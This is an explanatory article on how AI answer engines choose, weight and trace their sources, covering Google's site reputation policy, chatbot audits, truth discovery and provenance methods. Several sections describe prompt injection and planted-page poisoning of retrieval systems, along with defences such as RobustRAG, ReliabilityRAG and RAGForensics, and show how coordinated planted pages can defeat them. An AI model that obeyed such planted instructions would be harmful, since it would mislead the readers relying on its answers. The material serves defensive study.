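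In 2024, Google introduced a site reputation policy to address borrowed authority. The policy is meant to stop companies from publishing material on a trusted website mainly to exploit that site's standing in search, as the antivirus vendor does with its newspaper article. Later that year, Google clarified that the policy could apply even when the newspaper's own staff supervised the material. When Google's reviewers find a violation, they apply a "manual action" to the affected section, which lowers its pages in search results or removes them.

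Google's case depends on its quality score being largely site-wide, which lets a vendor that rents space on a famous site benefit from part of that site's score. Readers may take the vendor's high ranking as a sign of quality, while a careful volunteer who tests antivirus programs on a lesser-known site ranks lower. In its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google says the practice harms search quality and warns that applying the EU's Digital Markets Act too broadly could keep it from dealing with real threats to the integrity of its results.

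Publishers and the European Commission have objected on grounds of fairness. In November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was demoting news sites for carrying material from commercial partners. The Commission regarded this practice as a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. A newspaper may hire a specialist firm to run product reviews or discount codes, which readers may find useful, and the income can pay for reporting. A manual action can cut off that income. Google writes the rule, decides who has broken it and considers the first appeal, and it also competes with publishers for advertising. Publishers that depend on search traffic can hardly switch to another search engine, because Google handles about nine in ten queries.

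Both arguments can be right about different pages. The vendor's flattering article and an outside specialist's honest review can be produced under the same commercial arrangement, and a rule about who produced the text can't distinguish them.

After discussions with the Commission, Google changed its enforcement from 30 August 2026 in the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The change applies to people searching from the EEA, wherever the publisher is based. For people searching from elsewhere, a manual action still directly affects the section's position. Within the EEA it does not, but Google may separate the section in its systems so that, "over time, it ranks independently from the rest of the site". The same paid article could therefore rank lower in New York than in Paris. Publishers can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones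 can then take the dispute to mediation.

The European approach could meet both sides' main concern. If Google scores the section separately, the vendor can no longer use the newspaper's reputation, and a good review section can still rank well on its own. The words "may" and "over time" matter because the section could keep benefiting from the newspaper's reputation in Europe until Google separates it. The announcement gives no timetable and doesn't mention AI answers. Since Google's AI features rely on its core ranking systems, the change probably affects which pages reach them too.

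The Digital Markets Act defines ranking broadly enough that it seems to include AI answers. The definition covers the relevance a search engine gives to results, whatever technology presents them and even if the user sees only one. The Act forbids designated "gatekeepers", including Google, from ranking their own services above similar ones from other companies, and requires them to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. It doesn't require them to rank accurate sources first. Companies without gatekeeper status have none of these duties under the Act when they run answer engines.

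In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025, which lets the regulator set rules for the company. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Such an opt-out would let publishers refuse the AI feature without leaving ordinary search. Showing that a ranking is fair is harder, because publishers need to know a good deal about the criteria before they can contest a decision, and advertisers can use the same information to imitate trustworthy sites.

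## Filtering and weighing sources after retrieval

After an answer engine retrieves pages, it can remove some, give some more weight than others, or write its answer in a way that limits the harm from any one bad page. Companies disclose little about which of these methods they use, so most of the evidence comes from outside audits of chatbots and experiments on research systems.

### Lists and ratings

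An allowlist admits pages only from approved websites, and a blocklist removes pages from named ones. Both check only the web address, so they are fast, take little computation, and aren't affected by a page's wording. They can also prevent some of the mistakes models make. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda lookalikes. A list of exact addresses would tell the two apart if someone had already entered the right one.

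Lists work badly for sites that nobody has reviewed. A blocklist lets all of them in, while an allowlist keeps all of them out, even one run by a volunteer who tests antivirus programs carefully. New sites can also appear faster than reviewers can check them. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site that resembles a local newspaper, registered its web address on 30 May 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), an unrelated local outlet reported on the site about ten weeks later and identified the organisation behind it as American Independent Media.

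NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its $4.95-a-month browser extension would show a trust score next to every source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes false information, corrects its errors and discloses its owners. These criteria describe a publisher's general conduct, so a site with a high score can still get a particular story wrong. The extension labels sources only after the chatbot has used them, so it doesn't change the answer.

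A developer can turn such scores into an allowlist by setting a minimum. NewsGuard is doing this itself with a news chatbot that uses only sources it has rated as reliable. According to Pew Research Center, NewsGuard will share revenue with those publishers, which gives them a direct financial interest in their ratings.

Ratings are also politically disputed. American conservatives have accused NewsGuard of marking down right-leaning outlets, which the company denies. Axios argues that no chatbot can give "neutral" answers that satisfy everyone when the American left and right disagree about basic facts. Any list of reliable sources has the same problem.

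Raters also have to decide whether to judge a source by its owner or by its accuracy. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots, counts a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as a material flaw, alongside factual errors and partisan slant. An accurate answer can therefore fail because of who owns its source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) assessed ownership and accuracy separately. Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them, but they mishandled false narratives less often.

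### What got through before the 2026 midterms

In September 2026, Politico Magazine published an audit in which NewsGuard analysts examined seven chatbots' answers about the US midterm elections. The analysts used prompts involving 12 partisan sites that look like local news, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells source ratings, and Politico did not replicate its work.

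| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site, out of 24 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Only one of the 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, though other links sometimes followed.

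The audit is better evidence that such sites appear in chatbot answers than of how often voters see them. The analysts chose the sites beforehand, so ordinary election questions might produce lower rates. Each chatbot gave 24 answers, and the counts for ChatGPT and Copilot differ by only four. NewsGuard warns in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, because chatbots and the available reporting change. The audit also counted political ties, not false claims. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't show that the chatbots favoured the left.

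A month later, NPR found a similar problem. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put him first and cited the Beacon.

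It isn't clear what kept this network out of Google's products. It could have been a blocklist, a low quality score for new sites, or a different index. Gemini still cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit. Chatbots also differ in the sources they use for elections. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced five models' searches about Senate races and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Differences in how often chatbots cite partisan sites therefore don't have to come from lists.

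An engine could also keep a partisan page and tell the reader who publishes it. That would have addressed the audit's most consistent finding without anyone deciding which campaign material voters may see. But it only works when someone knows who the publisher is, and NPR could not find out who ran the Beacon.

### Giving accurate sources more weight

A list either admits a source or excludes it. A weighted vote can let every source contribute, with more accurate sources counting for more. Take a yes-or-no question where nothing favours either answer in advance, and let *p* be a source's accuracy, the probability that it gives the right answer. A source with an accuracy of 0.9 is nine times as likely to answer "yes" when that is true as when it is false, so its "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by nine. In general, a "yes" multiplies those odds by *p*/(1−*p*) and a "no" divides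 them by the same number. If the sources make their mistakes independently, these factors can simply be multiplied together. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each source is:

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The probability model for websites in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) produces this same weight when a question has only one possible wrong answer.

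Suppose the question is whether Product A catches most new viruses. The laboratory, with an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 2.20, answers no. Several review sites, each with an accuracy of 0.65 and a weight of 0.62, answer yes.

| Sites answering yes | Their total weight | The laboratory's weight | Winning answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sites | 1.86 | 2.20 | No | 58% |
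| Four independent sites | 2.48 | 2.20 | Yes | 57% |
| Four copies of one text | 0.62 | 2.20 | No | 83% |

The fourth independent site is enough to overturn the laboratory's answer. But if all four sites copied the vendor's press release, they should count as a single piece of evidence, at 0.62. A system that mistakes the copies for independent reviews will choose "yes" when "no" has an 83% chance of being right. Language models tend to favour repeated text, so they are prone to the same mistake even without a formal vote.

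A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its answer carries no information. One that is right only 35% of the time has a weight of −0.62, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". Using the accuracy itself as the weight would give weak sources too much influence. Two sites that are each 65% accurate would total 1.30 and outweigh the laboratory's 0.90, although the laboratory is still more likely to be right.

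Agreement between independent sources means more when a question has many possible wrong answers, because the sources would seldom make the same mistake by chance. If there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, a source's weight in Dong and colleagues' model becomes ln(*np*/(1−*p*)). If there were ten plausible wrong answers for the year a company was founded, the laboratory would have a weight of 4.50 and each review site 2.92, so two review sites that independently gave the same year would outweigh the laboratory. This doesn't hold for popular myths, since people who get the answer wrong tend to make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues describe a version of the model that allows for this by using how often each answer actually appears.

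### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The formula needs each source's accuracy, and checking the facts by hand is slow. Truth discovery instead estimates accuracy from how sources agree. It rates a source as more accurate when its answers are likely to be true, and an answer as more likely to be true when accurate sources give it. Each estimate depends on the other, so a computer has to find both by repeated calculation, as with PageRank.

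Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, apply the idea to RAG:

1. The system writes test questions about what the documents claim, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and has a language model answer each one from each source separately.
2. It gives every source a weight of 1 and takes a weighted vote on each question, treating differently worded answers with the same meaning as one answer.
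3. It scores each source by how often its answers matched the winning ones, ignoring questions that the source didn't cover.
4. It turns these scores into new weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, the system consults the most reliable relevant sources and takes another weighted vote. Hwang and colleagues report that the system consistently beat their comparison systems when sources varied in reliability. They built the sources for those experiments by mixing factual documents with generated misinformation, so they knew each source's true reliability, which nobody knows for sources on the open web.

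Dong and colleagues at Google had tried truth discovery at a much larger scale with Knowledge-Based Trust (KBT). They wanted an alternative to links, which they considered a measure of popularity. They pointed out that gossip sites often had high PageRank scores while some little-known sites were very accurate. They used 16 programs to extract simple facts from web pages in the form of subject, property and value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". From 2.8 billion of these facts, they estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

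The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the websites did. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two falsely give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the eight pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. A simple count would produce a tie and might attribute the programs' errors to accurate pages. KBT therefore estimates the accuracy of the programs and the pages separately. An answer engine has the same problem when its model misreads a page, so Hwang and colleagues discard answers that don't match the text they supposedly came from.

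Dong and colleagues proposed KBT, a research system, as an additional signal to use with PageRank. Their paper doesn't show that Google Search adopted it. KBT can check only claims that fit its simple format. "Product A is excellent" doesn't fit, so the vendor's paid article could get a good score for correct dates and company names.

A majority of sources working together can defeat truth discovery. Suppose five sites answer ten yes-or-no questions, and a vendor secretly controls three of them. The vendor's sites answer eight questions correctly but give the same false answers to the two about Product A. The other two sites get all ten right. With equal weights, the false answers win by three votes to two. The vendor's sites then match the winning answer every time and score 1.0, while the honest sites score 0.8, the reverse of their real accuracy. Under Hwang and colleagues' rule, each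 vendor site now gets a weight of 4 and each honest site a weight of 3. The false answers win the next vote by 12 to 6, and further rounds give the same result.

If the vendor had controlled only one site, the other four would have outvoted it and its weight would have fallen. The method therefore reduces the influence of scattered errors but increases that of coordinated ones. Dong and colleagues' calculation can start from outside information instead of equal weights, for example by checking sites against Freebase, a public database of facts. The result then depends partly on who wrote the database, much as TrustRank depends on who picked the seeds. Detecting copies would also help, but Dong and colleagues considered this an open problem for billions of sources.

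### Answering from each page separately

A weighted vote needs a separate answer from each source, but most systems have the model read all the pages together. A hidden instruction on one page to ignore the others, a kind of attack called prompt injection, could then spoil the whole answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed RobustRAG to keep planted pages from corrupting the final answer. It has the model answer the question from each page separately, so a planted page can corrupt only its own answer. One version then extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword, so repeating a word on one page doesn't raise its count. If eight pages about the world's highest mountain produce "Everest" and a planted one produces "Fuji", the system keeps "Everest" and drops "Fuji". The model then writes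 its final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the pages again.

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues can prove that no planted page would change the result. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question. Suppose the system reads ten pages and an attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked page. If six of the nine remaining pages support answer A and three support B, the planted page can raise B only to four, so A wins whatever that page contains. If the split is five to four, the planted page could create a tie, so there is no guarantee.

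Xiang and colleagues proved that, with one planted page among ten, Mistral-7B would answer 71% of multiple-choice questions correctly under any attack, even by someone who knew exactly how the defence worked. For questions that needed a short written answer, the keyword version of the defence guaranteed 38% accuracy on one dataset and 26% on another.

In actual attacks, RobustRAG did much better than its guaranteed minimum. On 100 questions about current events, Mistral with ordinary RAG got 69% right without an attack, 5% when one page contained planted instructions, and 16% when one page contained planted false statements. With RobustRAG's keyword method, it got 71% right without an attack and 72% under either attack. But the keyword method loses a lot of detail in longer answers. For short biographies, another model's quality score fell from 78.4 out of 100 to 64.8 even without an attack.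 RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG.

The guarantee has important limits:

- Useful honest pages must outnumber planted ones. When five of the ten pages were planted, the guaranteed accuracy fell to zero.
- It covers attacks but not honest mistakes. If most pages repeat a common error in good faith, RobustRAG will repeat it too.
- Proving that an answer is safe requires knowing the correct answer and which pages are honest. Researchers can do this for a test set, but a user can't get a certificate for a new question.
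- It counts pages, not publishers. A vendor who gets six of the ten pages to carry the same press release has a majority.

The experiments also used 2023 models and questions that a single page could answer. Comparing products across several pages is harder when the model reads each page alone.

### Adding search rank to the defence

RobustRAG treats all pages alike. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) adds the search engine's ranking, assuming that a high-ranked page is generally more reliable and harder to plant. Like RobustRAG, it answers from each page separately. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other. The system looks for the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model writes the final answer from that group. If two groups are equally large, the system picks the one with the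 higher-ranked pages.

The number of pages matters more than their rank, which only breaks ties. Suppose the laboratory's report and two independent reviews rank first to third and find Product A poor, while two of the vendor's pages rank fourth and fifth and praise it. The system keeps the first three because they form the larger group. If the vendor gets two more pages into the results, its four pages become the largest group and the system discards the laboratory's top-ranked report.

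Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten pages after inserting instructions to give a wrong answer into one of them. The current-events figures are percentages of correct answers, and the biography figures are scores out of 100 assigned by another model.

| Method | Current events: no attack | First page attacked | Tenth page attacked | Biographies: no attack | First page attacked | Tenth page attacked |
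|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG was almost as accurate as ordinary RAG when there was no attack and much more accurate under attack. It kept its advantage in the biographies because it passes whole pages instead of keywords to the final step.

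Shen and colleagues also prove that as the number of pages grows, the chance of selecting a planted page falls towards zero. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are planted and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. With 40 honest pages, the checker would have to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 1.25% of honest pairs. The checker they used scored about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. In experiments, ReliabilityRAG tolerated a worse checker than the proof allows. When the researchers randomly reversed 30% of the checker's results, the system still got 62% to 64% of current-events answers right with Mistral, depending on which page they attacked.

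For longer lists, the system draws small random samples of pages, favouring those ranked higher. With 50 pages, the top page is about 170 times as likely as the last to be picked in each draw. A planted page near the bottom reached the final selection for only 0.8% of questions, compared with 61.4% for one in first place. The defence is therefore weakest against someone who has already fooled the search engine, such as a vendor whose paid article ranks first because it is on a newspaper's website.

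ReliabilityRAG was slower, mostly because the model had to answer from each page. With Mistral on one powerful graphics processor, it took 0.61 seconds for ten pages instead of 0.17, and 1.32 seconds for 50 pages instead of 0.25. Most users of an answer engine would hardly notice the delay, but the extra computing would be expensive for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers. Their system would still pick one group of pages, though a better answer might describe the disagreement.

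### Telling the model which sources to trust

A simpler approach is to label each page's credibility and let the model weigh the pages. Hwang and colleagues describe earlier work that labeled documents as high or low in credibility based on their source's reputation and included the labels in the prompt. Developers can also train a model on labeled examples so that it learns to follow the high-rated document when two disagree, but this training doesn't correct wrong labels. Hwang and colleagues object that reputation may not match real reliability and that this approach doesn't suit obscure sources, which have no reputation to go by.

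The model can also rate the sources itself. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a small addition to a system for detecting disagreement between sources. The system splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every retrieved page. If some pages support a claim and others contradict it, the system sends details of the conflict to the model, which answers again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, this feedback raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated each page's trustworthiness first, accuracy rose to 85.19%.

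That last gain is only 0.16 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in roughly 800 questions, so it could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues call the result modest and preliminary, and they tested only one model. The pages came from Google's top ten results, so Google may already have removed most of the sources that a trust rating would catch.

Conflict reports could also mislead a model. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After receiving a report that several pages disagreed, it changed its answer, because most of those pages looked authoritative and wrongly stated that chewing the gum was also illegal. Such errors were uncommon. Across the four models tested, when the system had found a conflict, a second attempt made 1.6% to 3.9% of correct answers wrong and corrected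 37% to 74% of wrong ones.

### Checking that citations support the answer

An answer engine can also check its draft before showing it. A citation check compares each sentence with the page it cites to determine whether the page supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A developer can use a second language model for this check and have failing sentences removed or rewritten. These checks address a weakness documented in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which compared eight AI search engines and found them all bad at citing news.

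Current models are fairly good at detecting when sources disagree about a claim. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini-3.5-Flash whether sets of documents contained both support for a claim and evidence against it, and it answered correctly in 93% of 2,293 cases. When they examined 50 of its apparent errors, they found that the test's labels were wrong in 28. But checking every claim against every page is slow. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, took about six hours to process the full set, or nearly ten seconds per case.

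Simpler checks look only for supporting evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that a common method accepts a claim if any retrieved document supports it, even when others contradict it. In their example, an answer with six claims gets a perfect score, although four also have evidence against them. An engine that checks only the page it cites will also miss these conflicts.

Even a thorough check can only compare the answer with the pages the engine retrieved. Suppose the vendor's article falsely states that Product A stopped every virus in a test, and the laboratory's report, which would contradict the claim, is missing from the results. An answer that repeats the claim and links to the article passes because it represents the article accurately, but the reader still gets false information about the product.

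## Tracing where a claim came from

A link after a sentence seems to tell the reader where the sentence came from, but "came from" can mean several things. Suppose an answer engine writes that Product A stopped every virus in a test, and links to a computer magazine. The magazine may have copied the claim from the vendor's press release. The model may also have learned the claim in training and linked to the magazine only because it agreed. Researchers have separate methods for four questions about provenance:

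| Question | In the antivirus example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Who published this file? | Did the laboratory really issue this chart? | Signed credentials |
| Which document did the claim first appear in? | Did the magazine copy the press release? | Comparing texts and dates |
| Which retrieved passage caused this sentence? | Did the model rely on the magazine's article? | Removing passages and measuring the effect |
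| Which training data taught the model this fact? | What had the model read about Product A before it searched? | Training the model to name documents |

### Who published a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards group that includes Google, publishes a standard for signing media files. It calls the signed record "Content Credentials". A laboratory could sign a chart of its test results in four steps:

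1. Its software writes statements about the chart, called assertions, such as who made it and how they edited it.
2. One assertion contains a hash of the chart, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The software lists the hashes of all the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with the laboratory's secret key.
4. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a "manifest", which it can store inside the file.

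According to the explanatory site ImgKey, the hash leaves out the manifest, since adding it would otherwise change the hash. A reader's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. If someone has changed a number in the chart, the check fails.

A valid signature is useful only if the reader knows whose it is. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, bases trust on the signer's identity. C2PA (2025) describes lists of trusted signers and of trusted services that certify when someone signed a file. As with TrustRank's seeds, somebody has to decide who belongs on the list, but here being listed confirms only identity. The vendor could sign a false chart with its own key, and the chart would pass every check. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA is not built to fact-check content.

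Credentials are also easy to lose. A screenshot of the chart doesn't include the manifest, so a missing manifest is not evidence of forgery. C2PA's remedy is an invisible watermark or a recorded fingerprint of how the image looks, either of which can be used to find a stored copy of the manifest. Slides from C2PA (2024) show a browser recovering lost credentials this way. Text is harder to protect. Version 2.4 of the standard has three ways to attach a manifest to text, according to a software library's documentation on PyPI, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. One hides the manifest in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting, but they would be lost when a language model rewrites the text in its answer.

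No company appears to have documented using Content Credentials to rank sources in an answer engine. Google's *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* describes showing them to people who open "About this image" in Search, which informs readers without promoting the page. Content Credentials would do little for ranking at present because few images carry them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, a tracker run by a standards body for the news media, had found them in 15 of 6,845 images by July 2026, or 0.22%.

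### Which document came first

To detect copying, a search engine can break each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and count how many two texts share. The vendor's press release contains the sentence "Product A blocked every virus in independent tests", which has six three-word shingles, starting with "Product A blocked" and "A blocked every". A website copies the sentence but changes "independent" to "recent". The usual measure of similarity divides the number of shingles the texts share by the number of different shingles in both:

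$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{4}{8} = 0.5$$

One changed word matters much less in a longer text. In a 500-word article it would alter at most three of the 498 shingles, and the score would still be about 0.99.

Comparing every pair of pages on the web would take too long, so engineers use a shortcut called MinHash. It uses a scrambling function to convert each shingle to a number, then keeps only the lowest number for each page. The chance that two pages have the same lowest number equals their similarity score. Repeating this with 100 different functions gives a good estimate of that score from 100 numbers per page, however long the pages are.

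Shingles miss copying when the copier rewords the text. "No virus got past Product A when outside laboratories tested it" has no three-word run in common with the press release. Embeddings would still place the two sentences close together, but they would do the same with sentences from two reviewers who ran separate tests and agreed. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong test date, is better evidence of copying because independent writers rarely make the same one.

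None of these comparisons shows who copied whom. A search engine needs dates to work that out. A page's stated date may be wrong, and the date a crawler first found the page depends on how often it visits the site. A certified time stamp shows that a file existed by a given time, but someone else may have published the claim earlier without one.

When publishers syndicate an article, letting another site republish it, they can identify the original by having the copy carry a "canonical" tag, a line of code that gives the address of the preferred version. GSQi (2025), a search consultant's site, warns that Google treats the tag only as a hint and that some republishers want it to point to their own copy. In an earlier case study, GSQi found that Google often ranked the syndicated version above the original and sometimes showed the wrong site's logo.

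### How often answer engines credit the wrong page

In CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT's search to identify the sources of 200 quotations from 20 publishers. It got 153 partly or entirely wrong and expressed uncertainty only seven times. It credited a *New York Times* article about whales to a site that had plagiarised the whole piece, and an *MIT Technology Review* article to a site that had syndicated it. These two cases show that ChatGPT could credit a copy instead of the original, but the Tow Center did not count how often it did. OpenAI called the test atypical and complained that it had not seen the data.

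The Tow Center repeated the exercise in February 2025 with eight products and 1,600 queries, using excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. Columbia Journalism Review reported that more than 60% of the answers were wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies of *Texas Tribune* articles in three queries out of ten, although Perplexity and the *Tribune* had a partnership. ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of an article from *USA Today*, which blocks ChatGPT's crawler, so a publisher that opts out can still lose credit to a republisher. Still, few people use an answer engine to identify quotations, and the companies have since replaced these models.

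Later audits used more ordinary questions. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 31% of answers about the news had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions (AIB, *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*). Gemini had significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025).

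Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 140 recent Canadian news articles. When the models had search on and were asked a general question about the topic, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site. Only 1% to 16% of answers, depending on the model, named the outlet whose article the researchers had started from. When the question named the outlet and asked for citations, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers. Bridgman and Owen conclude that leaving out the name is a design choice. That is plausible, but repeating a name from the question is much easier than working out who broke a story.

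Bridgman and Owen also tested larger and smaller models with search turned off, using 2,267 news stories. The models knew at least something about 74% of the stories published before their training ended, and 92% of the answers that showed this knowledge gave no source. Claude, one of the models tested, was among the language models that helped code the responses, though the researchers checked the work.

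Several outlets usually cover the same event, so an answer that doesn't name the *Toronto Star* may have drawn on another newspaper's report. If it did, the omission is fair. To check, someone has to find out which page the model used.

### Which passage caused the sentence

Context attribution tests which text made a difference to an answer, by taking text away. The best-known method comes from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*. It works like this:

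1. Split the retrieved pages into small pieces, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, about half on average.
3. Without generating a new answer, calculate how likely the model would now be to write the original sentence.
4. Repeat with other random selections, 32 times in the basic version.
5. Find the set of weights, one for each piece, that best predicts those probabilities.

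The prediction has the form

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where *f(v)* is the probability of the original sentence, *vᵢ* is 1 if piece *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *b* is a constant. The weight *wᵢ* is the piece's score. The fitting method, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which suits the problem because a handful of pieces usually account for a sentence.

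In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of writing that Product A stopped every virus. The chance stays near 90% when a forum post is missing from the model's sources, but falls to about 20% when the vendor's article is missing. The article therefore gets a high weight and the post a weight near zero, regardless of which one the answer links to.

A simpler method, leave-one-out, removes one piece at a time, so it needs a separate calculation for every piece. It can also miss the effect of duplicated text. If two pages carry the same press release, removing either one changes little because the other is still there. Random selection removes both about a quarter of the time, which reveals their joint effect. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, ContextCite needed 32 calculations for 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. On two small models, ContextCite predicted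 the effect of removing text better than the alternatives they tried.

Thirty-two extra calculations per sentence is still a lot, and later methods reduce the computation needed. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, partly by using a smaller model for some of the calculations, which is faster but less accurate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to predict the effects of removal from the model's attention, the internal numbers that govern how much each word draws on the others. Raw attention is a poor substitute, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it did almost as well as ContextCite on one model but quite badly on the other.

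### When the model already knew

Context attribution has trouble with facts that the model could also have produced from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often this matters by changing facts in the retrieved passages. If the passages dated an event to 1982, the researchers might change every 1982 to 2005, including in titles, and ask the question again. The model had used the passages if it answered 2005 and its memory if it still answered 1982.

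Six open models with up to about 15 billion parameters drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their testable claims from memory. The rate generally rose with model size within the Qwen family, but a mid-sized Llama model had the highest rate. The four larger models still attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims that came from the passages.

These rates depend on the test. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was only a few years off and 17.6% when it was more than a century off, presumably because the larger error was less plausible. In about a quarter of cases, that model also gave a more useful answer, which included the date from the passage, the date from its training, and a warning that the source seemed to be wrong.

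Abbas and colleagues then checked whether existing methods could tell the two kinds of claim apart without editing the passages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model they tried. Automatic citation checks did no better. The researchers attribute this to models choosing citations that agree with what they have already written. But in this test the edited passages contradicted the claims from memory, so the checker must also have missed those contradictions.

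The most successful approach compared how likely the model was to write the disputed date with and without the passages. It averaged 0.79, but when Abbas and colleagues used it to flag claims, more than half the flags were false alarms. It detected facts the model had already learned, but a model can still take such facts from the passages. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) instead look for signs of memory in the model's internal activity, but their method doesn't certify which source a particular answer used.

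### Finding the page behind a bad answer

Planted text is easier to trace because it usually makes a model write something it would not have written from memory, so removing the text has a large effect on the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted hidden instructions into retrieved text, and ContextCite ranked the instruction as the most influential piece more than 95% of the time.

A high score doesn't show that text is malicious, since the laboratory's honest report would also score highly if the model relied on it. *ContextCite* therefore proposes having a person inspect the top-scoring pieces, but someone has to notice the bad answer first. Outsiders can seldom use this method on a commercial product, because they need the retrieved text and the model's probabilities, which companies generally don't reveal.

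An investigator who finds one planted page may not have found them all. If a vendor has planted eight pages and the model reads five at a time, deleting the first five lets the other three move up. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) addresses this with RAGForensics, a system that repeatedly retrieves the top pages for the question and identifies those responsible for the wrong answer, until no planted text remains among the top results. Checking the entire collection would take too much computation and wrongly flag more legitimate pages.

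The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes another system, RAGOrigin, which combines a page's search rank, its similarity in meaning to the question and its effect on the output. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to find the exact characters responsible for a claim, so that an operator could remove one planted sentence from a long forum thread and keep the rest.

### Which training document taught the model a fact

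When a model answers from memory, there is no retrieved passage to remove. Ordinary training doesn't teach it to connect a fact with the document it came from, so Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, added that connection:

1. They gave each document a unique label and inserted the label into its text.
2. They continued training an existing model on the labelled documents.
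3. They trained it to answer questions and then give the label of a supporting document, using examples from half of the documents.
4. They tested it on the other half, where it had seen the labels but had never practised citing them.

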